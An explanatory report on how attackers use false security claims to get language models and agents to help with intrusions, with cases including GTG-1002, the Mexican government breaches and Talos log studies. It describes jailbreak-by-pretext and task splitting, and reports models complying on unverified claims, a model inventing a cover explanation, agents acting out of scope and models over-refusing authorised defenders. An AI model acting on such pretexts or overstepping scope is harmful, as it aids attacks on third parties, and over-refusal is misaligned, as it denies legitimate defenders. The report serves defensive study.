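# Security claims as cover for AI-run attacks, and how to verify an agent's stated purpose

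## What separates a security test from an attack

A security pretext is a false or unverified claim that some activity is defensive, authorised or research, made to get help or avoid suspicion. The claim is easy to make in computer security because people who protect systems, like attackers, spend much of their time looking for weaknesses, breaking in through them and writing up how they did it. Language models can now do a good share of this work for whoever asks, and people who want to attack somebody else's system have reason to call it defence, as the operators of a 2025 espionage campaign did when they used Anthropic's model Claude. The company that provides the model, the owner of the system or an investigator looking at the damage afterwards may then have to decide how far to believe the claim.

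### The same techniques on both sides

A clinic's booking website might give each appointment its own page, at an address ending in a number. If the site checks that visitors have logged in but not whose appointment they are opening, a patient can see a stranger's appointment by changing the number. This flaw is a vulnerability. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies define a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit.

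Suppose three people find the same flaw in a clinic's website: a tester hired by the clinic, a curious patient who works in IT, and a thief who sells medical data. Each scans the site to learn which pages it has, then changes a number in a request and reads what comes back. Each also writes down where the flaw is, how to reach it and what it exposes, because a buyer of stolen access needs much the same details as the person who will repair the site. The three visits can leave identical entries in the clinic's server logs.

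A security test differs from an attack in what the target has agreed to and who receives the findings, not in technique. The clinic agreed only to the tester's visit. Its agreement covers only its own site, so the hired tester would be attacking if they sent the same request to the clinic next door. The clinic also set limits, such as letting the tester read a record but not alter one. The tester's findings go to people who can fix the flaw, while the thief's go to people who will use it.

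Security tests and attacks can use the same methods, and official definitions reflect this. One definition of *penetration testing* in the public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has testers launch real attacks on real systems with "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers". Some software built for security work can also be used in attacks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classed 60 of 113 AI systems built for security applications as directly offensive or usable for both attack and defense. Even a single request can serve either purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to scan a private codebase for common weaknesses, which could be a company checking its own product or the first step of a break-in. A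 request whose answer would help both a defender and an attacker is a dual-use request.

### From a weakness to a working attack

Knowing about a flaw, demonstrating it and using it are different things. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how language models handle dual-use requests, splits every task along these lines into security analysis, proof of concept and exploit. Security analysis explains the flaw, which here is that the booking site doesn't check whether the visitor owns the booking. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw exists, short of a working attack. The curious patient could open two accounts of her own and show that one can read the other's appointment, without seeing any stranger's data. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or cause damage, such as a short program that runs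 through all the booking numbers and saves every page.

The work needed to turn a proof of concept into an exploit depends on the flaw. At the clinic, it is a few lines of code. Saebo and colleagues give an example that takes more work, a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. The proof of concept only crashes the program, while a public exploit opens a remote command line on the server. The researchers had specialists score proofs of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores where less work remained before an attack, and then asked two models to build exploits with and without the proofs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with level 4 proofs and on 15 of 27 without them. At level 3, the gain was much smaller, from 14 to 17 of 24.

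Somebody who asks for "only a proof of concept" may be asking for nearly the whole attack. Specialists do not always agree on which kind of case they are looking at. Pairs of scorers gave the same score 52.5% of the time, but they agreed on whether the risk was lower or higher in 82.4% of cases.

### Attacks with permission

A penetration test is an attack that testers carry out on a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. It goes further than a vulnerability assessment, which typically runs automatically and does not exploit the weaknesses it finds (Happe, Cito and Wachter, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). Before the test, the owner and the tester agree on its scope, meaning the systems, dates and actions that the permission covers. A clinic might allow the tester only to read data from its booking site and database, for two weeks in March.

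Testers often describe how they will test in an accompanying document. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of an industry standard for penetration tests, distinguishes the scope, which defines what the testers examine, from the "rules of engagement", which define how they examine it. NIST (2008) describes such rules as detailed guidelines and constraints set before the test starts. The clinic's rules might require the tester to stop at the first real patient's record and call the IT director.

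A red team has permission to act as an adversary against a whole organisation. At the clinic, it might start from the booking site and try to reach the pharmacy's computers. It often does this without warning the staff who watch the network, so that managers learn whether anyone notices. According to NIST's *red team* entry, the objective is to improve security by demonstrating what successful attacks would do and which defences work.

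The clinic can also give permission to people it has never met. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, an organisation publishes which of its systems outsiders may examine, how they may do so, and where to send their findings. A bug bounty programme adds payment for responsibly reported vulnerabilities. CISA and its partners advise organisations to make the scope as wide as possible, because attackers won't keep to it, but to limit researchers to the least exploitation needed to confirm a flaw. They suggest forbidding acts such as copying, editing and deleting data. Under such a policy, the patient with two accounts of her own is a permitted researcher. If she runs the program that saves every page, she breaks the policy, even though the site and the flaw are the same and she may still mean well.

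In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw, the software's supplier and often an intermediary share what they know, prepare a fix and inform the public. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, published by CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes persistent disputes over when to publish, in how much detail and to whom. A researcher who publishes a proof of concept before a fix exists may want to force a slow supplier to act, but doing so also helps attackers. Where the results go is therefore usually good evidence of purpose, though in some cases it is poor evidence.

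### Agents and the people they act for

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, with limited human direction. An agent with the clinic's web address and a command line can scan the site, find the numbered pages, write the program that copies them and draft a report while its user does something else.

The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and there may be several. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, lists three: Anthropic, the business that builds a product on the model, and the product's user. For a security test, the clinic hires a testing firm, an employee of the firm instructs an agent, and that agent may give part of the job to other agents. Each step is a delegation, the passing of limited authority from a principal to an agent or from one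 agent to another, and at each step somebody can leave out a limit or misdescribe the permission.

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, starts from this gap: the party that runs the agent and the party that authorises the test may differ, and the boundary of the test belongs to the client. As for responsibility, Happe and colleagues argue by analogy with the law of principals and agents that a user who delegates a task keeps responsibility for its foreseeable results. They assume that neither the model nor the tool around it has hidden malicious instructions.

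### Three ways a security purpose can mislead

A person can lie to a model about their purpose. For example, a thief might ask for a program that saves all of a clinic's bookings and say that the clinic has hired him. The model and its provider have to judge that claim, and the clinic never hears it.

An agent can give outsiders a false purpose. For example, it might tell a clinic's help desk that it is running an authorised test, or label its own traffic as academic research. The clinic then has to judge the claim without seeing the agent's instructions. The agent may have every reason to think the claim is false. It may also be repeating what a lying principal told it, in which case the lie has misled both the agent and the clinic.

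An agent with a real security task can exceed it even if nobody lied about its purpose. For example, the clinic's agent might follow a link from the booking site to a payroll company's server and start testing that. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how readily this happens. They gave 40 people, in 20 matched pairs, the same practice network, the same authorised scope and eight hours for a penetration test. One member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. All 20 people with the agent told it the scope at the start, but 15 of them went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with the agent took 505 out-of-scope actions in total, compared with 8 in the other group.

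Four people made most of those 505 actions, but when Yu and colleagues excluded them and their partners, the proportions were still 11 of 16 against 2 of 16. The rate may not apply to other models, since the researchers tested only one configuration and chose it partly because it seldom interrupted security work with safety objections. Testers with the agent also found nearly three times as many flaws on average, so some of the excess may come from doing more work. Every tester would still have passed a check on whether their stated purpose was true.

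### Five questions in place of one

Nobody can directly check whether a stated purpose is genuine, so it helps to ask five narrower questions, each with its own evidence.

| Question | What bears on it | At the clinic | What a good answer leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is asking? | Authentication: proof that a party is who it says it is | An employee of a testing firm, using a verified account | Whether anyone hired her for this job |
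| For whom? | The contract, and each delegation after it | The firm, on behalf of the clinic | Whether the clinic agreed to this particular test |
| Against which system? | The target's address and its owner | The booking site, which runs on a hosting company's machines | Whether the hosting company has to agree too |
| With whose permission? | Authorisation: permission from someone with authority over the system to do stated things to it | A letter from the IT director that names the site, dates and actions | Whether the tester will keep to it |
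| Did the conduct stay within it? | A record of actions, set against the scope | Two test accounts opened, no real patient's page | What becomes of the findings later |

People who pass a check on identity, authorisation, conduct or purpose fail one of the others more often than everyday speech suggests. A certified tester with an impeccable record may have no permission to test a particular site. A stranger may have that permission. CISA and its partners suggest that organisations consider accepting anonymous reports, and their sample policy treats research as authorised if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The people in the study by Yu and colleagues had identity, permission and an honest purpose, but most of those with an agent still went outside the permitted scope. Somebody who probes a hospital's systems without permission, out of real concern for its patients,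 has an honest purpose but may be breaking the law. A hired tester can also follow every rule during a test and sell her notes a month later.

The evidence is also divided among several parties. The model's provider has the request and the account that sent it. The clinic has the traffic and knows whom it hired. The testing firm has the contract and possibly the agent's logs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, treats identification, authentication, authorisation, delegation and logging as separate problems in managing agents. An organisation can solve one of them without making progress on another.

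### Why intention has to be inferred

The five questions omit intention because no party has access to it. An honest tester and a competent liar will word a request the same way. Linder and colleagues conclude that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from the request alone. Actions are somewhat better evidence, but a test and a theft begin with the same steps, and a person can change their mind along the way.

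The person's purpose then has to be inferred, and evidence is stronger the more likely it is to come from an honest tester than from an attacker. Either could easily say "the clinic hired me", so that claim should count for very little. Confirmation from the clinic, through a phone number the person didn't supply, should count for much more because an attacker would find it hard to arrange. A week of activity that stays within the agreed systems is further evidence of honesty, though weaker if the person knows someone is watching.

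Agents add a further difficulty, because the principal's aim is separate from the process that produced the agent's action. The agent's written reasoning may not reveal that process. Happe and colleagues warn that a language model may invent a justification for an action after taking it, so the explanation also needs checking. Booth and colleagues pose an open question to the industry: how might an agent convey the intent of its actions? Even a perfect method would convey a false purpose if the principal had supplied one. For an operator who must account for a test afterwards, dos Santos asks for something more modest: what the agent did, to what, under whose authority and with what result.

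## How attackers have used a security pretext with AI

In most documented cases of a security pretext involving AI, people told a language model that they were doing security work. AI companies have published cases from their own records, and in 2026 outside researchers added more from chat logs that attackers had left exposed online. There are fewer documented cases of an agent giving outsiders a false purpose. In one, an account called hackerbot-claw described itself as a security research agent while it attacked software projects.

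### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, which can write programs and run commands. The company's investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. They judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they named GTG-1002, was behind it. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

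Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose each target and entered it into a framework they had built around Claude Code. The framework divided the attack into small jobs and gave them to separate instances of the model. One instance might scan a network while another tried stolen passwords on a list of servers. Nearly all the tools were open-source programs that penetration testers also use.

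Human operators stepped in at the main escalations, such as moving from scanning to breaking in or choosing which data to take. In one break-in for which Anthropic gave a timeline, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators lied to it about the purpose. According to the full report, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. In a shorter summary, Anthropic wrote that they told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm. The operators may have done both, but a provider could check only the first kind of claim, by asking the firm if the user named one. Giving the model a job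 title tells the provider nothing about the user. Neither account mentions any proof that the targets had agreed to a test.

Splitting the work into separate tasks left the attackers with less to explain in their cover story. At the clinic from the earlier examples, a model asked to check whether a password works on a server could be helping an administrator who has just reset it. A model asked which columns of a database hold personal details could be helping with a privacy review. If the clinic agreed to neither task, together they make up most of a theft of patient records. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators' framework tracked how the tasks fitted together and collected the results, so a safeguard that judged one request at a time would have had little reason to block any of them.

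The splitting can only be part of the explanation. Anthropic also reports that Claude tracked campaigns over several days and fully documented them, including the stolen credentials. Some instances must have seen much of the operation, and the attackers still needed the claim of defensive testing to persuade them.

Anthropic's systems eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, though Anthropic has not said which signal they picked up. At the peak, the framework made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary and corrected this a day later. Even the lower rate is far too fast for human hackers, but it is evidence of automation more than of hostile purpose, because a tester with permission could run an agent just as quickly.

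By the time Anthropic acted, the group had taken data from some of its victims. A fair amount of what Claude reported was useless, including credentials that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

### What the critics wanted to see

Many security specialists were unimpressed, chiefly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders could not tell without these indicators whether the same campaign had hit them too. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont suspected that Anthropic had left them out because existing defences would probably catch the open-source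 tools anyway. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database.

Anthropic had written that it notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. That helps the victims it knew about but no one else. The closest thing to a public reply came ten months later, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) included attackers' addresses and domains, but these belonged to other groups.

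Outsiders therefore still rely on Anthropic's account for most of what happened. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists the personas and the task splitting in its entry for the campaign. But nearly every line of the entry cites Anthropic's report, so it adds no independent confirmation.

Other sceptics doubted that AI agents could carry out a multi-step attack without human input. Later evidence has weakened this objection. It includes logs published by sources other than Anthropic or any other AI company.

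### A bug bounty claim in Mexico

In December 2025, an attacker began breaking into Mexican government bodies. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty and asked it to run a penetration test on the federal tax authority. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, was looking online for traces of recent attacks when it found a long set of the attacker's conversations with Claude that somebody had left open to the public.

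The attacker then added rules that did not fit the story, such as deleting logs and command history. Claude objected that bug bounty hunters don't need to hide their actions and have to document them for their reports. Comparing what a user claims to be doing with what the user asks for is a good check because it needs no outside information.

The attacker gave up arguing with Claude and gave it a long set of written instructions instead. Claude then ran commands on government networks, though it occasionally refused. According to the cybersecurity news site Hackread, Gambit counted 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, and nine affected agencies. The attacker gained access to 195 million taxpayer records at the tax authority alone.

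Several parties dispute parts of this account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. OpenAI, whose models the attacker also used, said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. But Gambit recovered 2,597 reports on the stolen data that Gambit says an OpenAI model wrote.

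Gambit's findings also have outside support. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the company's own examination of more than 350 files from the attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos found that the attacker had seriously compromised the utility's office network, and that Claude had then picked out a server connected to the industrial control systems without the attacker asking for one. Claude ran an automated password attack on the server, which failed.

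### What attackers' own logs contain

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store records of their conversations on the user's machine. Attackers sometimes put those records online by mistake, as a researcher explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, collected and studied such logs, along with the instruction files and programs stored near them, to work out how skilled each operator was, what they wanted and how the model responded. It published the results in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026).

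The researchers found that, most of the time, the operator just said the work was allowed and the model went ahead. They found no sophisticated encoding or similar trickery. Claims to own the target were among the most common. Operators also succeeded by calling the work a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems built for the purpose. In many cases the models required no proof.

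| What the operator claimed | How the model responded | What came of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To be testing protection against traffic floods on a home network | Built the flooding tool, then objected repeatedly as the real use became clear | The operator kept the tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions |
| To be playing in a capture-the-flag contest | Took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions | Access to recordings from live surveillance-camera services, some almost a day long; an attempt to take over a server failed |
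| At times, to own the site or server | Ran more than 500 commands across 64 sessions, but refused one exploit without written authorisation | About 1.9 million passwords tried, with no successful login |
| To be a penetration tester whose targets were all approved in advance | Read this claim from its saved memory at each new session | Scanning tools and a chatbot for cryptocurrency scams |
| To be hunting for bounties | Often demanded proof of authorisation, but sometimes continued when the operator repeated the claim | Bounty reports that the researchers thought were probably of low value |

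The television case shows how a late refusal can fail. By the time the model began to doubt the story, the operator had a working tool and wanted help only with repairs.

An unverified claim could also outweigh evidence the model had already noticed. One operator planned to email tens of millions of addresses about changes to the recipients' accounts on a website. The model objected that many recipients had never signed up, but dropped the objection when the operator said they were old users. It also made up an explanation for why the address lists carried other companies' names. The operator's claim was about customers, not security, but the model accepted it without checking, as the other models had accepted claims to own a server.

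Some operators relied more on dividing up the work, as GTG-1002 had. A toolkit called Hephaestus used more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 playbooks, and no single agent had the full objective. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that a model had resisted.

Some people in the logs seem to have been telling the truth about doing security work. One had prepared a workspace for a real private programme on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform. The operator listed which systems were in and out of scope, limited the model to tests that needed no login, and told it to save evidence of every finding. The operator finished with more than 40 documented findings and a draft report for each. The researchers judged the work legitimate, and the model had helped without objection.

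The researchers admit that it is often hard to tell whether an operator has a client or has invented one to persuade the model. The operator who tried 1.9 million passwords had test spreadsheets, a staging site to work on and a report attributed to a security company, which suggest a real consultant. But the same person acknowledged that one address belonged to a shared hosting service, not the target, and later tried passwords on it anyway.

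The researchers conclude more broadly that the models' safeguards gave little protection on any platform. The cases show that an unsupported claim was often enough, but the researchers give counts for single cases and no total for all the logs, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They also recorded models asking for a bounty programme's address or a written scope, as a careful human consultant would. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they must also support people who research vulnerabilities for a living.

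### When honest researchers use the same words

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) has the clearest published example of a pretext changing a model's answer. It describes an actor with links to China who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses on a system the actor had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The actor then presented the task as part of a capture-the-flag contest, and Gemini returned information that could help exploit the system. The actor apparently learned from this and used the same story in many later requests, including some about phishing and hidden programs for controlling web servers.

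An Iranian state group known as TEMP.Zagros or Muddy Water posed as a student working on a final university project, or as the author of a paper on cybersecurity. When it asked for help with a script, the text it pasted in contained the script's encryption key and the address of the server from which the group controlled its malware. Google used these to disrupt the wider campaign. The pretext had not obviously failed, but the group had to show Google its real attack code to get help with it.

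Google conceded that the contest requests would have been harmless from a real competitor. It was less careful about this distinction in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). That report describes a group called UNC2814 that had Gemini act as a senior security auditor or an expert on embedded devices, and used it to look for flaws in router firmware. The report includes an example of what Google called "false narratives", which it said supported jailbreaking, an attempt to get round a model's safeguards.

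*Mark of the Prompt*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the request Google attributes to UNC2814 is how honest researchers talk. People audit router firmware all the time, and telling a model about one's expertise is a normal way to get a useful answer. According to the post, the request looks sinister only because of the attribution, and nobody would have flagged it if it had come from one of the router maker's own security engineers. The post also argues that Google cannot call the persona a jailbreak unless it shows that Gemini refuses the same request without the persona.

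The objection is right about the persona. Without a plain question for comparison, it is impossible to know whether the persona made any difference. It may not even have been false, since a state hacker looking for flaws in a router is researching an embedded device. In the 2025 contest case, the AI did refuse and then help, but that was a single exchange, and only controlled experiments can separate the effect of the story from chance or other changes in wording.

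Google may still have been right to act against the accounts. If it had good evidence of who was behind them, it had reason to act however innocent the words were. But Google has not published enough for outsiders to check the attribution, so an honest researcher cannot know what would set them apart from an attacker.

### Bounties and testing tools in criminal hands

Some people in these cases had a real connection to security work. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software company and took data from thousands of its customer organisations. The same person claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also infiltrated and extorted. They also appeared to collect bounty reports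 for information about particular targets.

Anthropic reports the payouts as the attacker's own claim and does not say that it confirmed them with the companies. If they are genuine, the attacker could have shown a model's provider receipts from a bounty programme for valid findings, which would have been better support than a cover story. The receipts would have proved that this person had once reported a flaw through the proper channel, but not what the person did with other flaws at the same company.

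Attackers have also adopted security testing software. PentAGI is a publicly available framework that has AI agents carry out the stages of a penetration test. According to Anthropic, two unconnected intruders used frameworks of this kind. A Russian-speaking extortionist moved on from hotel booking platforms to AI companies and attacked about thirty of them in roughly four days. A French-speaking activist, working entirely on stolen API keys, targeted 42 European political parties, media organizations and think tanks and broke into at least 14 of them.

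Google Threat Intelligence Group found a suspected Chinese actor using two similar tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Strix uses several agents to find vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

The extortionist kept a scope file for each target, but it was only a work plan, since no owner had agreed to any testing. A provider or investigator who finds such a file, or recognises the traffic of a well-known testing tool, has learned that somebody is working methodically. They still need to ask the target's owner whether the testing was agreed.

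### The cases that nobody recorded

All of this evidence comes from operators who were caught. Anthropic could see only how GTG-1002 used Claude, and Google likewise sees only how attackers use Gemini. The Talos researchers could read only logs that operators had carelessly exposed, and Gambit found the Mexican conversations through similar carelessness. Operators who tell a convincing story, work slowly and secure their servers are probably missing from the record, and a pretext may work best for them.

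The record is also limited by what companies choose to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. All of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and says that their extra safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harm. The safeguards may well explain why it found none, but it may also have missed some misuse.

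The reports also don't estimate how many honest users make the same claims, because they examine only what known attackers said. If one in a thousand people who mention a capture-the-flag contest is an attacker, a provider that refused them all would turn away 999 honest people for each attacker it stopped. If one in five is an attacker, it would turn away four. The reports can show that attackers use the claim, but not how suspicious a provider should be when a user makes it.

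When a model refuses to help an attacker, its provider may not see the attack continue on another model. Cisco Talos tracked a Spanish-speaking operator who wanted to find flaws in applications that run inside Telegram. The first model refused despite a good deal of persuasion, so the operator switched to one without such restrictions. The new agent copied at least one application's entire database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

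## What a stated purpose is worth when a model decides whether to help

When somebody asks a language model for help with a security task, the model often has to make its first decision from the request alone. Nobody has checked who the user is or asked the target's owner, and the model has not yet done anything an observer could compare with its instructions. A sentence such as "I'm testing this for a client" may be the only direct evidence of purpose, and anyone can write it.

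The model may write a refusal because its developer trained it to, or the provider's filter may stop the exchange before the model replies or partway through. The filter is separate software that checks requests and answers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes safeguards of this kind, which monitor for signs of suspicious activity and can lead to temporary limits on a user's access.

### Three rules for reading a request

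The simplest rule is to trust the stated purpose. A model following this rule would write a program that saves every page of a clinic's booking site for someone who says the clinic hired them, but not for someone who says they want to sell the records. The rule gives honest testers everything they need, but it stops only attackers who admit what they are doing, and few seem to, judging by the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos studied.

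A provider can instead ignore the stated purpose and judge the request by its technical content. A hired tester and a thief who ask for the same program then get the same answer. That answer depends on how much harm the program could do and how much it would help defenders.

The third rule combines the other two. A provider might answer low-risk requests from anyone, refuse the most dangerous ones whatever the user says, and consider the stated purpose only for requests in between. It then has to decide how much weight to give a stated purpose that has no evidence behind it.

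Some models have followed the first rule when they shouldn't have. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to copy files, probably containing passwords, from cloud storage and then delete the access logs. The models refused when the request began with an openly malicious introduction and complied when it didn't. The task was the same both times, so an attacker could get help just by leaving out the introduction.

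### Rating the content of a request

Linder and colleagues propose rating each request on five properties and setting aside the user's stated purpose. To find these properties, security specialists wrote and rated harmless, dual-use and malicious requests. They then looked for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the properties until they found no more obvious such pairs.

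One of their examples is a harmless request to review a company's DNS settings, which tell other computers where to find its website and email. The user asks for a safer configuration if it won't slow things down much, or a report on the trade-offs if the model is unsure.

| Property | What it measures | Rating for the DNS review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none |
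| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user meant to attack | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer contains | Practitioner, with roughly 3 to 10 years of experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Quite uncommon |

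Each provider has to write a policy that turns the ratings into a decision about whether to answer. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies, two of which allow the DNS review. The strictest accepts only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it rules out the review. The researchers acknowledge that this policy would block many useful defensive requests.

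The framework separates requests on the same topic by how much the answer would contribute to an attack. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing. A list of common security weaknesses contributes a little, and an exploit for each weakness contributes a lot. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable systems on the internet and run the exploits against them, the model would be carrying out nearly the whole attack. A rule that banned or allowed "vulnerability scanning" would treat most of these requests alike.

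Purpose still matters indirectly, through the frequency rating. Linder and colleagues treat a request that honest users rarely make as only a weak sign of malice, because administrators do some legitimate jobs just once a year. This evidence is better than the user's own word because the user can't change how often other people ask for something. But the specialists found frequency highly subjective to rate, since each relied on their experience at the companies they had worked for, and the researchers recommend using real usage data.

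The framework rates one request at a time, so it does not yet address attackers who split their work across several requests, as the GTG-1002 operators did. A provider would also need software to do the rating, which Linder and colleagues leave for others to build.

### Content rules in use

Anthropic has published the categories of use behind the filters on its Fable 5 model. The filters are meant to block some uses whatever the reason, such as writing ransomware or hiding from security software, although Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things in this category. They are meant to allow benign uses, such as fixing insecure code, analysing logs and taking malware apart to see how it works. Between these are a low-risk category, which includes scanning public systems, and a high-risk category, which includes penetration testing, bug bounties and writing exploits.

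Anthropic says that good and bad uses in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The wording of a request can't establish either, so the company blocks the whole group on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be honest. This would block the clinic's tester as well as the thief. The filters also have a "safety margin", larger for Fable 5 than for Anthropic's earlier models, so they block many harmless requests that look a little like dangerous ones.

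Anthropic and OpenAI both offer ways around these blocks that require more than a sentence in the prompt. Under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, professionals can apply for permission to do high-risk work on those models. OpenAI has trained a model to refuse fewer requests of this kind and offers it only to vetted users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

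OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. It also advises users to focus on a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they don't need. Following that advice can make the request itself safer, which is consistent with a rule that judges requests by their content. But a tester whose job is to write the exploit can't follow it, even if she is honest about her purpose.

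### Defenders who mentioned their permission

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that models were less helpful after being told that the work was authorised. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Everyone who wrote a prompt was an authorised defender, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

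Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 21.8% of prompts that contained a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" or "authorized", and 11.6% of the others. When prompts used offensive terms such as "exploit" or "payload", the models refused 50.0% of those with a sign of authorisation and 28.7% of those without. The researchers suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers who make them falsely.

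The larger difference is based on very little data. Judging from the published rates, about 130 prompts contained a sign of authorisation and only about ten of those also contained an offensive term, so the 50.0% refusal rate probably represents five refusals. The researchers found the signs by searching for keywords, including "competition" and "our network", which a student could use without claiming permission for anything. Their automatic refusal detector also overcounted. In a sample of 200 responses, it marked 50% as refusals, while human reviewers marked 35%.

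Campbell and colleagues also tried to test whether the claims caused the refusals. They had a language model rewrite prompts without the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they appear to have rewritten only the prompts the models had refused, in which case the rate could not have risen. The models might have answered some of those prompts on a second try, even unchanged. In the one rewritten prompt they print, "competition" became "challenge", but the user still had the harmless purpose of improving their skills.

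The study is stronger evidence that mentioning permission didn't help these defenders than that it hurt them. The models most often refused requests about making systems harder to attack (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%), but refused none about analysing logs. The data included no attackers, so the study can't show whether the same caution stopped any.

### Ten models on 430 tasks

CyberDualEval, the benchmark by Saebo and colleagues, includes both safe and risky requests. Each of its 430 vulnerable programs has three tasks (analysis, proof-of-concept and exploit), and each of the resulting 1,290 requests starts a fresh session on an isolated network.

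The researchers treat every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. For the proofs of concept, they use the specialists' four-level score for how little work remains before an attack:

- Level 1 shows only that the bug exists, usually by crashing the program. An expert would need to do major new research to attack with it. There are 99 of these tasks.
- Level 2 gives an attacker limited control, such as overwriting a small part of memory. A seasoned researcher could finish the job. There are 58.
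- Level 3 gives an attacker a dangerous capability, such as making a server contact machines inside a private network, but an experienced engineer still has to adapt it. There are 80.
- Level 4 already does the damage, or would do it after somebody swapped in a different command or file name. There are 193.

By this standard, a proof of concept for the clinic's booking flaw would be level 4, because an attacker would only have to change the number. Saebo and colleagues count levels 1 and 2 as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

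| Model | Safe proofs of concept refused (of 157) | Risky proofs of concept refused (of 273) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol | All | All |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro and GLM 5.3 | Almost none | Almost none |

The five models in the top row also refused every exploit. Among them, GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 requests for plain analysis, while Opus 5.5 refused nearly half. The three models in the bottom row are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Together they refused 15 of 3,870 requests and succeeded on about 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

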